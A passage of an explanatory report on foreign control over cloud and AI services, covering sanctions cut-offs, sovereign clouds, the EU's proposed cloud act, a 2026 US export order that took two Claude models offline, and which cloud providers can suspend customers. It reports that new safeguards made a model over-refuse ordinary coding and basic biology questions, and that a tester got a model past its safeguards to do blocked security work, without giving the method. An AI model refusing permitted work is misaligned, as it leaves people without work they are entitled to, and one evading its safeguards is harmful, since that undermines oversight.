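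Microsoft replied that it had been in touch with the court since February "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", but had never stopped serving the court. Both accounts can be true, because Khan could lose his address while his colleagues kept theirs. Microsoft's statement doesn't specify who disconnected him. Microsoft executive Hugh Milward told a House of Commons committee that the court had made the decision, but the company later asked the committee to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. If the court did disconnect its own prosecutor because of the sanctions, the US achieved its aim without anyone at Microsoft switching off his account.

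The sanctions later reached the court's judges. Nicolas Guillou, a French citizen living in the Netherlands, lost access to American services although neither country supports the sanctions, according to the Journal of Political Inquiry's *How the American Cloud Rules Over Europe* (2026). A Canadian judge said in late 2025 that Amazon's Alexa had stopped working for her. Rubenfeld and Coyle reported in *EU court ruling may limit reach of US sanctions* (June 2026) that a recent judgment of the EU's highest court appeared to weaken the effect of such sanctions within the EU. That may help a European who sues a supplier, but a supplier with an American parent could still face US penalties for obeying a European court.

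### An Indian refinery and a European switch

On 18 July 2025 the EU itself imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, in which the Russian oil company Rosneft holds a 49.13 per cent stake. Nayara owns about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity and 7 per cent of its petrol stations, according to S&P Global.

Within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's e-mail, Teams and other services. Nayara said it had received no warning and could not reach its own data, although it had paid for its licences. Staff switched to an Indian e-mail provider, Rediff. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, which issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July. The services were back by the next hearing, on 30 July.

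Thyagarajan reported in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that the court let Nayara withdraw its petition because the services were working again, and left it free to return to court. No judge ruled on whether Microsoft had been entitled to stop the services, though Nayara presented the outcome as a decision in its favour, according to WorldECR (2025). Microsoft said it was also talking to the EU about keeping the services running, so the lawsuit may not have been the only reason they came back.

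Nayara's refinery cut its output in the same weeks, but mainly because shipowners wanted to end their contracts and the company ran short of fuel storage, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). The loss of e-mail was a serious nuisance but did not stop the refinery.

The Indian objection is about authority more than damage. Nayara argued that neither Indian nor American law required Microsoft to act, and the Indian government does not recognise other countries' unilateral sanctions. An Indian company had lost access to its e-mail because of an EU decision in which India had no say.

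### Required, cautious and chosen cut-offs

To the customer these events look alike, but the companies acted for different reasons, and the possible remedies differ too.

Sometimes the law requires a company to cut off customers. Kabachynskyi reports in *Russian Users Face Digital Blackout as Sanctions Cut Off Key Services* that since September 2024 the United States has barred American firms from providing Russian companies with certain IT services, including cloud services for business-management and design software. The law probably also required Microsoft's original cut-off of Amsterdam Trade Bank, since the bank was on the American sanctions list. No promise to customers would have prevented that cut-off. The bank needed either an American licence or a supplier outside American jurisdiction.

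Nayara's cut-off looks more like caution. Christakis found no public evidence that the EU ordered it. Under the Commission's guidance, services can count as "economic resources", which EU companies may not provide to anyone on the EU sanctions list. Microsoft has European subsidiaries and staff, and could not easily be sure that none of them helped serve Nayara. Suspending everything before asking questions was the safest course for Microsoft, though not for its customer. Microsoft's refusal to help the Dutch trustees also looks like caution, since the judge thought the risk was small.

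In October 2019, Adobe announced that it would cut off Creative Cloud and Document Cloud throughout Venezuela because of an American order. Within weeks it had obtained a US licence and restored them. Governments could prevent many of the cut-offs that companies make out of caution by quickly clarifying what their sanctions allow.

Microsoft chose to withdraw services from an Israeli military intelligence unit in September 2025. Its standard terms prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians, according to Microsoft (2025), and it announced a formal review nearly six weeks before it acted. Brad Smith, the company's president, did not cite any sanctions. He told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft, like every company, decided what to offer its customers. The unit's remedy was to switch providers, and intelligence sources said that it planned to move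 the data to AWS, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*.

Anyone who objects to foreign switches on principle has to object to this one too, because a foreign company judged a country's armed forces and withdrew part of their computing. Many people who dislike foreign switches will still approve of this one.

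The American order that cost foreign users two Claude models in June 2026 was a legal requirement, and so is the November chip rule.

### American clouds with European staff

American providers responded to these fears in 2025. On 30 April, Microsoft promised to "uphold Europe's digital resilience regardless of geopolitical and trade volatility" and to expand its European capacity by 40 per cent. In June it added controls that let European staff oversee support access and let customers keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's systems.

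AWS went further with its European Sovereign Cloud, which has separate infrastructure and staff who live in the EU. AWS designed it to keep running if it loses its connection to the rest of the world. Google offers a version of its cloud through European partners, such as S3NS, a company linked to the French defence group Thales. Microsoft, Google and Oracle also sell "air-gapped" systems, which run without any outside connection.

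In November 2025 the German software company SAP signed an agreement with Microsoft about Delos Cloud, SAP's service for government customers. SAP said it would keep Microsoft's services running on Delos Cloud in an emergency, including one caused by sanctions, according to Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025).

These arrangements differ in who could still stop them.

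| Arrangement | Who owns it | Whose law binds the owner | Who supplies updates | How long it could run if cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary European region of an American cloud, with a promise of continuity | The American provider | American law; EU law for its European business | The provider | Not at all, if the provider closes the account |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon | American law; EU law for its European business | Amazon | Through a lost connection; less clearly if Amazon's head office has to obey an order |
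| Delos Cloud | SAP | German and EU law; American law still binds Microsoft | Microsoft writes the software | Through an emergency, by SAP's promise, but with growing security gaps if updates stop |
| Air-gapped system on the customer's premises | Usually the customer owns the machines and the provider owns the software | The customer's national law; American law for the provider | The provider | Until a licence expires, a part breaks or a security gap becomes too dangerous |
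| European-owned provider, such as OVHcloud | European shareholders | EU law; foreign law for any subsidiaries abroad | Its own staff and outside software makers, some of them foreign | Indefinitely as far as a foreign owner is concerned, but it still needs foreign chips and some foreign software |

Microsoft's promise of continuity helps against cut-offs that a company chooses or makes out of caution, because a customer can hold the company to it. It is much weaker against cut-offs required by law, because an American parent company that receives a valid order has to break either the promise or the law, and the penalties for breaking the law are usually worse.

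Delos deals with this by putting a German company, SAP, in charge of the machines. SAP could refuse an American order that Microsoft could not. But it would still be running Microsoft's software, and complex software doesn't stay safe for long without security updates. It is hard to say in advance how long SAP could manage without them. A few months would give a ministry time to move its work elsewhere in reasonable order, but a few days would not.

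If the insurer's agent calls a model on the developer's machines in the United States, a sovereign European cloud can keep the orchestration software running after a foreign shutoff, but the agent loses its model. This is one reason some governments want open-weight models running on machines in their own countries.

### The EU's proposed law

The Commission's Cloud and AI Development Act, published on 3 June 2026, would turn similar questions into conditions for selling cloud services to public bodies. It is still a proposal, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on 18 November. Parliament and the member states must still agree on a text, and most of the rules would apply only a year after the law enters into force.

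The Act would set four "assurance levels". The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) give the tests:

- Level 1 requires a provider established in the EU, with its equipment and customers' data there. An American provider's European subsidiary could qualify, and the criteria do not generally require it to withstand a foreign shutdown order.
- Level 2 admits foreign-controlled providers that can show they have prevented foreign disruption of the service. They must block remote features in foreign software that could disable a system, and have a plan for replacing that software if a foreign government restricts it.
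- Level 3 excludes foreign-controlled providers unless the Commission has approved their home country. An approved country must have no means of forcing a provider to degrade its service or to enforce sanctions that EU or national law does not accept.
- Level 4 allows no such exception, and the provider must also control the development of all its software.

American sanctions law would seem to disqualify the United States from the level 3 exception. But *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), by Irion with Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future, points out that the Commission would make that decision and could come under geopolitical pressure.

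Member states would decide which level each public service needs, and a service that needed a higher level would normally have 12 months to move, according to Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. Irion estimates that about 70 per cent of public-sector activities would stay at level 1. The Commission expects about 10 per cent to need the highest levels, according to the think tank ICLE. The strictest level, which includes defence, would cover roughly 1 per cent, according to Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*.

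For most public services, then, the Act would keep data in Europe without removing the foreign switch. Irion thinks the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to change it. The test also leaves out hardware, so a level 4 cloud could run entirely on American-designed chips. Irion criticises this omission because software and hardware dependencies are closely connected.

ICLE makes the opposite complaint, that the top levels require something nobody can deliver. It argues that no provider of major cloud or AI workloads can credibly promise that foreign governments and suppliers have no influence over its service. Both criticisms could be right, because the Act would require a great deal of a few services at the top levels and rather little of the rest.

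The Act would also give European suppliers a modest advantage in public tenders. Authorities would have to consider how much a bidder contributes to the EU's technology industry, with a suggested maximum of 15 points out of 120. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, calls the Act discriminatory and warns that it could split the market (Peters, 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*).

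The insurer would not have to comply, because the duties fall on public bodies and their suppliers. Some private operators of critical services could carry out the same risk assessments, and the Commission could later make those assessments compulsory for certain sectors. Connect Europe, which represents telecoms companies, has urged caution about extending mandatory requirements to private critical operators, according to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements*.

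### What sanctions would lose

If every country could protect its computing from foreign shutdowns, sanctions would be less effective. The EU sanctioned Nayara because its exports helped Russia earn money from oil during the war in Ukraine. Denying such a company modern software is one of the few ways a government can put pressure on it without using force.

How much pressure this adds is uncertain. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that when EU sanctions threatened Russian companies' access to Amazon's and Google's clouds, the Russian IT company Softline said it could promptly move customers off foreign services. Softline had a commercial reason to sound confident, but a cut-off does hurt most the first time, before the target has prepared a substitute.

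Sanctions can also harm people who have little to do with the target. Sebastiaan Bennink, a Dutch sanctions lawyer, told GTR that the failure of Amsterdam Trade Bank would not hurt Putin's government much, while the bank had 93 employees in the Netherlands. He saw a lesson in this about aiming sanctions better, a more limited conclusion than giving up the power to cut off services.

The EU does not propose to give up its own power to cut off foreign customers either. The Act's protection against foreign sanctions does not cover sanctions that are legitimate under EU or national law, so a European provider would still have to apply the EU's own. An Indian company in Nayara's position could therefore lose service from a fully sovereign European cloud, just as Nayara lost service from Microsoft. To avoid this, India would need its own cloud, and each of its smaller neighbours might too. Christakis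 considers this wasteful, because every country would pay again for the same infrastructure, and risky, because isolated systems miss fast security updates from abroad.

### Leaving the switch with the government at home

A domestic switch has its own dangers. If only local companies run a country's computing and only local law binds them, a government that wants to silence a newspaper or an opposition party can order every available host to drop it. China's regulators already have this kind of power over AI services. The best protection for a critic can be a foreign host the government can't reach.

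Khan's case supports both this view and the opposite one. He lost his e-mail account because it depended on an American company, and he got a new one from a company in Switzerland, which is outside the EU. If the Dutch government had wanted him cut off, having several foreign suppliers under different governments would have protected him better than a single national provider.

The Israeli case is harder for supporters of purely national clouds to answer. The military unit rented services from Microsoft, a foreign company with its own rules, so Microsoft could withdraw them. If the unit had used a state-owned cloud, nobody outside Israel could have withdrawn its services.

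Christakis would allow foreign cut-offs under shared rules. Democracies would agree on how sanctions apply to digital services, consult each other quickly when their laws conflict, protect essential services and give customers a way to object. He admits that the political climate is poor for such an agreement. The agreement would help a company like Nayara only if it included countries such as India, and India would then have to accept some of the sanctions it now refuses to recognise.

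## The 2026 US order that took two Claude models offline

In June 2026 the US government sent Anthropic a letter barring foreigners from using two of the company's AI models. Within hours Anthropic had switched the models off, so Americans lost access too. The government did not run any of the computers involved.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to vetted organisations that wanted to find security flaws before attackers did. About 200 firms had access to it through this programme, called Project Glasswing (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

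A couple of weeks earlier, the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos, Axios' *They screwed us* reported. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had withdrawn the access without needing a threat.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn that users could bypass the models' safeguards. At 1 p.m. the next day, officials told Anthropic to withdraw both models.

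Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to withdraw the models voluntarily before the government restricted them. The figure comes from an unnamed source who spoke of Anthropic as "we", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026), which relays an earlier Axios story. This deadline preceded the order and was not part of it. The order came later than threatened, at 5.21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

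The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, Anthropic would need a licence to supply either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including inside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted in News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

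At 9.26 p.m. AWS told Bedrock customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserves the notice. The shutdown therefore extended to another company's cloud about four hours after the letter arrived.

| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | Vetted Glasswing partners |
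| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | More than 100 US institutions, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| From 1 July | The public, with an extra safeguard | Approved US organisations, while Anthropic and the government discussed adding others |

### Why Americans lost access too

The letter still allowed Anthropic to serve Americans in the United States. But it took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A billing address shows roughly where a customer lives, but not their nationality. Checking passports would not have been enough either, because the export rules treat people on work visas as foreign, but not permanent residents.

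Business customers made this harder. When the hypothetical insurer's software calls a model, the API key identifies the insurer, but Anthropic can't see whether the claims handler behind the request is Canadian. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that companies might need their own controls wherever an internal tool or agent passed a foreign employee's request to a restricted model.

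The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out that barring them from the model could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Export law was an odd way to address this danger because it controls what foreigners receive, and an American criminal could have used the same gap in the safeguards. The shutdown applied to Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. With better identity checks, Anthropic could have complied with the letter and kept the model available to millions of people, any of whom might have misused it.

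### What kept running

All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable older model open to the public. Many customers could change a model name in their software and carry on with somewhat weaker results. If the insurer's agent had been using Fable 5, it would have switched to its second model that Friday evening.

Greenberg Traurig advised customers to look for less obvious connections, such as software that automatically adopts the newest model, and to check whether any supplier was still sending requests to the withdrawn models. It also cautioned against switching models without a review, since the replacement might need new testing or put the customer in breach of a promise about how it handles data.

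Customers who needed what the older models lacked lost more. Mythos users were mostly trying to protect important systems, and the shutdown weakened allied countries' cyber-defences, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Withdrawing a tool that finds security flaws hurts defenders as well as attackers, because both can use it.

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with developers in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June. It called Fable 5 "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). In its complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion argued that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had obeyed under threat of enforcement.

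### Two accounts of the bypass

Nobody disputes that a tester got Fable 5 to do some security work that its safeguards were supposed to block. The two sides disagree about how dangerous this was and how Anthropic reacted.

Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the bypass was serious enough to help make a cyber-weapon work. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company had at first dismissed the warning as "not a real issue". A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

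In its statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company also says the government helped test Fable 5 before launch and explicitly approved its release. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

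In a later account, on 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. But Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order did almost nothing to keep this ability from attackers, because those models stayed available.

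The public technical evidence favours Anthropic, though nearly all of it comes from Anthropic. The company reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. S&P Global reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export-control bureau, BIS, told a House committee that assessing such risks was CAISI's job. CAISI's reported view is hard to reconcile with an emergency recall. But strong safeguards can still have a serious gap, and officials may have relied on unpublished evidence.

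The argument about Anthropic's attitude is harder to judge because it rests largely on unnamed people describing private conversations. Anthropic was probably asked to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, since Politico also reported that Amodei had resisted such a request (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). But if officials first explained their concern that Friday afternoon, Anthropic had very little time to investigate it.

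### Amazon's three roles

Amazon, the reported source of the warning, was also a major investor in Anthropic, supplied it with computing power and sold its models through Bedrock. Anthropic confirmed that the report came from Amazon researchers. Jassy's role is less certain, because Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it and told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call".

Amazon stood to lose sales and perhaps some of the value of its investment, which makes a selfish motive less likely. But it also develops competing models, so it had something to gain. An outsider can't tell how much either interest mattered. The government could have made this easier to judge by publishing the technical findings and naming who checked them.

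If Amazon had only stopped offering Fable 5 on Bedrock, customers could still have used the model through Anthropic, Google Cloud or Microsoft. Amazon went to the government instead, and this helped get the model taken offline on all of these services. Amazon had some of the knowledge, while the government claimed the legal right to stop the model and Anthropic had the technical means to do it.

### Is using a model an export?

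Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations that BIS administers under it. These rules normally cover goods, software and technical information that leave the country. BIS can also privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation.

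BIS has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. Greenberg Traurig describes it as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national-security grounds.

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited two provisions. The first covers military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China. Lutnick applied it to every foreigner, including the British and the Japanese, and did not identify a military-intelligence use. The second allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

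Four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process attached to the second provision. Their letter to Lutnick contained twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). One signatory, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later. Kessler answered part of the consultation question in July, when he testified that other departments had not reviewed the order and that, in his view, they did not have to.

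Even if both provisions applied, Commerce would still have to show that using a model counts as an export. The regulations treat sending controlled technology abroad as an export, and releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export". An engineer in California who gives secret designs to a colleague on a work visa may therefore have exported them.

Model weights fit this rule fairly well, since they are the technology itself. But Fable 5's customers received only the model's answers.

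According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, calling that a release is a stretch. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release. The deemed export rules also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the programmer's original code from it.

Commerce could reply that a model's answers reveal some of the technology. In distillation, a company asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this. The essay argues that if the chance of reconstructing a program from object code does not make sharing that code a deemed export, the chance of distillation should not make ordinary use of a model one either.

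Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that a sufficiently dangerous answer might count as controlled technology, because the regulations cover information needed to develop controlled items, including equipment and software for cyber-attacks. That would support blocking some answers. To justify barring foreigners from the whole model, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers, which the two sides disputed. Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

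Congress seems to have doubted that export law covered remote use. On 12 January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill mainly targets foreign adversaries that rent American computing through the cloud. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026) and was not law when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. The vote does not prove that BIS lacked this power, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already has.

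None of these doubts delayed the shutdown. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening. It faced criminal penalties and had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, so it had strong reasons to comply first and argue afterwards. Legion's lawsuit raised the question of remote use, but the government lifted the controls a week after Legion filed it.

### How the models came back

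Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June, and the talks became intense and were held daily. Tom Brown, a company co-founder, dealt with Lutnick while Amodei kept his distance. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that this had helped to reduce friction.

On 26 June Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). These organisations could give their foreign employees access, and Anthropic's own foreign staff could use Mythos again. Anthropic could enforce this list, unlike a test of nationality, because a developer knows which organisation holds an account. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

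The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days before it went offline, returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July after nearly three weeks. The company promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's platform as quickly as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that the model was working on AWS the same day.

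Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognise the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, as they did under Fable 5's original safeguards. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Within days, some users complained of restricted coding and refusals to answer basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

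Anthropic also promised more broadly to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, report significant bypasses quickly, and provide staff and computing for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. Scores would depend on how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The June bypass, as Anthropic described it, would score low on at least the first of these.

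It is unclear which of these steps the government required, so another developer that took all of them would not know whether it had done enough. The four House members had asked for an answer by 26 June on the criteria for restoring access. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic that day referred to "significant progress" and "appropriate safeguards", and Axios could not establish how the company had resolved the government's concerns.

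### Approval, ridicule and alarm abroad

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order and thought it vindicated the Pentagon's earlier break with Anthropic. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, quoted by Kahn, argued that a firm that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Anthropic had warned that Mythos was too risky to release widely. That warning helps explain why officials took Amazon's report seriously, but it has no bearing on whether the bypass was dangerous or the order lawful.

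Dean Ball called the decision "cartoonish". He could not see why an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would stop Britain from using American models. He also speculated that people worried about AI's risks to humanity, perhaps including some Anthropic employees, might welcome anything that slowed AI development. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, feared that the order would persuade Chinese-born researchers in American labs to go home.

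Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, as Amodei had argued two days earlier, but objected to the lack of a fair and transparent process set by statute. Rozenshtein thought the order's legal basis was at least plausible but called the order "standardless". At the July hearing, Democrats complained about government by private letter, and the Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

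Foreign governments also objected to the order. A week earlier, a US national-security memorandum had stated that no company should be able to disable AI that American forces depend on without the government's approval. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* observes that Washington then made Anthropic do much the same to US allies. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country relying on others' technology could be "unplugged overnight". The partial clearance did little to reassure people like him, because the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were all American.

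### Later uses of the power

On the day of the partial clearance, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Wingrove and Metz reported that OpenAI had planned the release around a request from the administration, and there was no sign of a formal order. OpenAI released the model more widely in July.

Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June, developers can show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. Referring to companies that ignored this process, Kessler later told Congress that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The process is officially voluntary, but after what happened to Fable 5, developers may not feel free to decline.

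No second letter restricting the use of an AI model had become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that BIS has not sent one, since such letters are private and a company that received one might comply without saying so publicly.

The chip rule of November 2026 restricts foreign companies' remote use of advanced chips and removes model weights from the export-control list, as Morrison Foerster reported. The Biden administration had added model weights to the list in January 2025, but BIS never enforced that entry. The new rule did not turn the June order into a general policy, so BIS would probably have to write another rule or send another letter to take another model offline under export law.

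## Models sold through another company's cloud

When Anthropic withdrew its two models in June 2026, it asked AWS to remove them from Bedrock as well. Many businesses buy models through a cloud provider that already stores their data and sends them one bill. The developer and the provider have to agree on who runs the model, and whoever runs it can stop it without asking the other. Amazon Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform (long known as Vertex AI) and Microsoft Foundry all sell Claude, but they have different arrangements for who runs it.

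### Bedrock and Google

AWS itself runs the models on Bedrock. It keeps each developer's models in a separate AWS account that the developer can't enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. AWS also sets the rate limits. To slow down or cut off a Bedrock customer, or to turn off a model, Anthropic would have to ask AWS.

Customers don't need an Anthropic account to use Claude on Bedrock. AWS might tell Anthropic who they are, but it says it does not share their prompts or the model's answers. For Claude Fable 5 and its successors, Anthropic requires that a human be able to review traffic, and AWS does the reviewing. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers must let AWS keep their prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and Bedrock rejects requests from customers who don't agree. In June 2026 AWS still required users of certain models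 to let it share this data with the developer, but it has since dropped that requirement.

If AWS suspects abuse, it emails the address on the customer's account. It may suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer has broken the rules or doesn't reply, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. An insurer could therefore lose its model because the person who opened the account has left and nobody reads the mailbox. The rules include the developer's own, so AWS can enforce Anthropic's usage policy.

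Google's main version of Claude works in much the same way. According to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, Google runs the model, sets the rate limits and chooses the retirement date, which may differ from Anthropic's. Google also handles abuse screening and suspensions.

However, Anthropic has seen more on Google's platform. In August 2026, Google Cloud told customers that they could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only if they let Google share their prompts and answers with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Google may since have dropped this requirement, as AWS did. Anthropic's commercial terms also apply to Google's customers, so Anthropic may have a contractual right to suspend a customer there, but Google controls the machines.

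The developer keeps some control over a model sold through another company's cloud. Anthropic ships its models with safety filters, which run alongside a separate Google filter for images of child sexual abuse, according to Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. Such filters can block a dangerous request on Google's machines without anyone at Anthropic reading it. Google still decides whether to close the account of a customer who keeps trying.

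### Microsoft Foundry

Foundry customers pay for Claude through Microsoft, but Anthropic runs it, as Microsoft states. Some Claude models can run on either Microsoft's or Anthropic's machines, while Fable and Mythos run only on Anthropic's. Anthropic operates the service whichever company's machines are used, and it can review content that its safety systems flag, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*.

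Customers who use Anthropic's models through Microsoft Foundry accept Anthropic's terms directly. In documentation from April 2026, Microsoft said it would also give Anthropic each customer's contact details and usage. Anthropic can therefore identify, investigate and cut off a customer without Microsoft's help. Microsoft can also cut off the customer by closing its Azure account.

Some businesses dislike this arrangement. InfoQ (2026) quoted a Reddit user who said a client, a big Dutch bank, did not allow Claude through Foundry because of how the service handled data. The features the bank objected to would also help Anthropic stop a dangerous customer.

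| | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud (Google managed) | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs Claude? | AWS | Google | Anthropic |
| Does Anthropic see prompts? | No | For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as of August 2026 | Yes, and it can review flagged content |
| Does Anthropic learn who the customer is? | Not necessarily; the customer needs no Anthropic account | Unclear; Google once passed on access requests | Yes, from Microsoft |
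| Who screens for abuse? | AWS | Google, and Anthropic for the models above | Anthropic |
| Who can suspend a customer? | AWS | Google | Anthropic or Microsoft |
| How does a model leave the platform? | AWS removes it, sometimes at the developer's request | Google sets the date and removes it | Anthropic retires it on its own schedule |

Google has forwarded access requests to Anthropic since the Claude 3 models, when Anthropic approved each applicant, according to a forum reply in *Privacy, Vertex and Claude 3*.

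The last row of the table describes planned retirements, which give customers time to prepare. Google Cloud promises not to retire Fable 5 before 8 June 2027. Such a promise is little help in an emergency like the June 2026 withdrawal, when a post on Google's forum, *Anthropic updates on Google Cloud*, told customers only that Fable 5 would be "returning soon".

### Different rules on the same platform

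AWS sells Claude through Bedrock, which AWS runs, and through the Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic runs. Customers of the Claude Platform on AWS log in through AWS and pay AWS, but they accept Anthropic's terms and tell Anthropic their name, country and intended use when they sign up. Anthropic also sets their rate limits. AWS advises customers to choose Bedrock if they need AWS to run the model or to be the only company processing their data. Google Cloud now offers a similar choice between a version of Claude that Google manages and one that Anthropic manages.

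A firm therefore can't use its bill or the location of the machines to work out who can switch off its model. Anthropic uses AWS's computers for the Claude Platform on AWS, and Microsoft's for some of its Foundry service.

The rules can also vary by developer. For OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that its classifiers flag. For Fable 5, it keeps all traffic, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag. For Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, it keeps none. The difference is larger on Foundry, because Anthropic runs Claude while Microsoft runs many other developers' models itself. Microsoft processes the prompts sent to those other models and does not share them with the developers.

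Customers on these platforms can also switch off models for themselves. A firm's administrators can block DeepSeek's models on Bedrock across the organisation, for example. But AWS warns that the block does not cover copies of DeepSeek that employees have imported or run directly on rented machines.

### Sending the warnings to the customer

Anthropic wants someone to keep traffic for 30 days so that misuse spread over many sessions and accounts can be found. Banks, law firms and other regulated businesses struggled to use models on these terms.

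Anthropic announced its answer in September 2026. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer can keep the records in its own cloud storage. Anthropic's software searches them for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and sends any warning to the customer. Nobody at Anthropic has to read the records. The system is meant to work the same way on all three cloud platforms.

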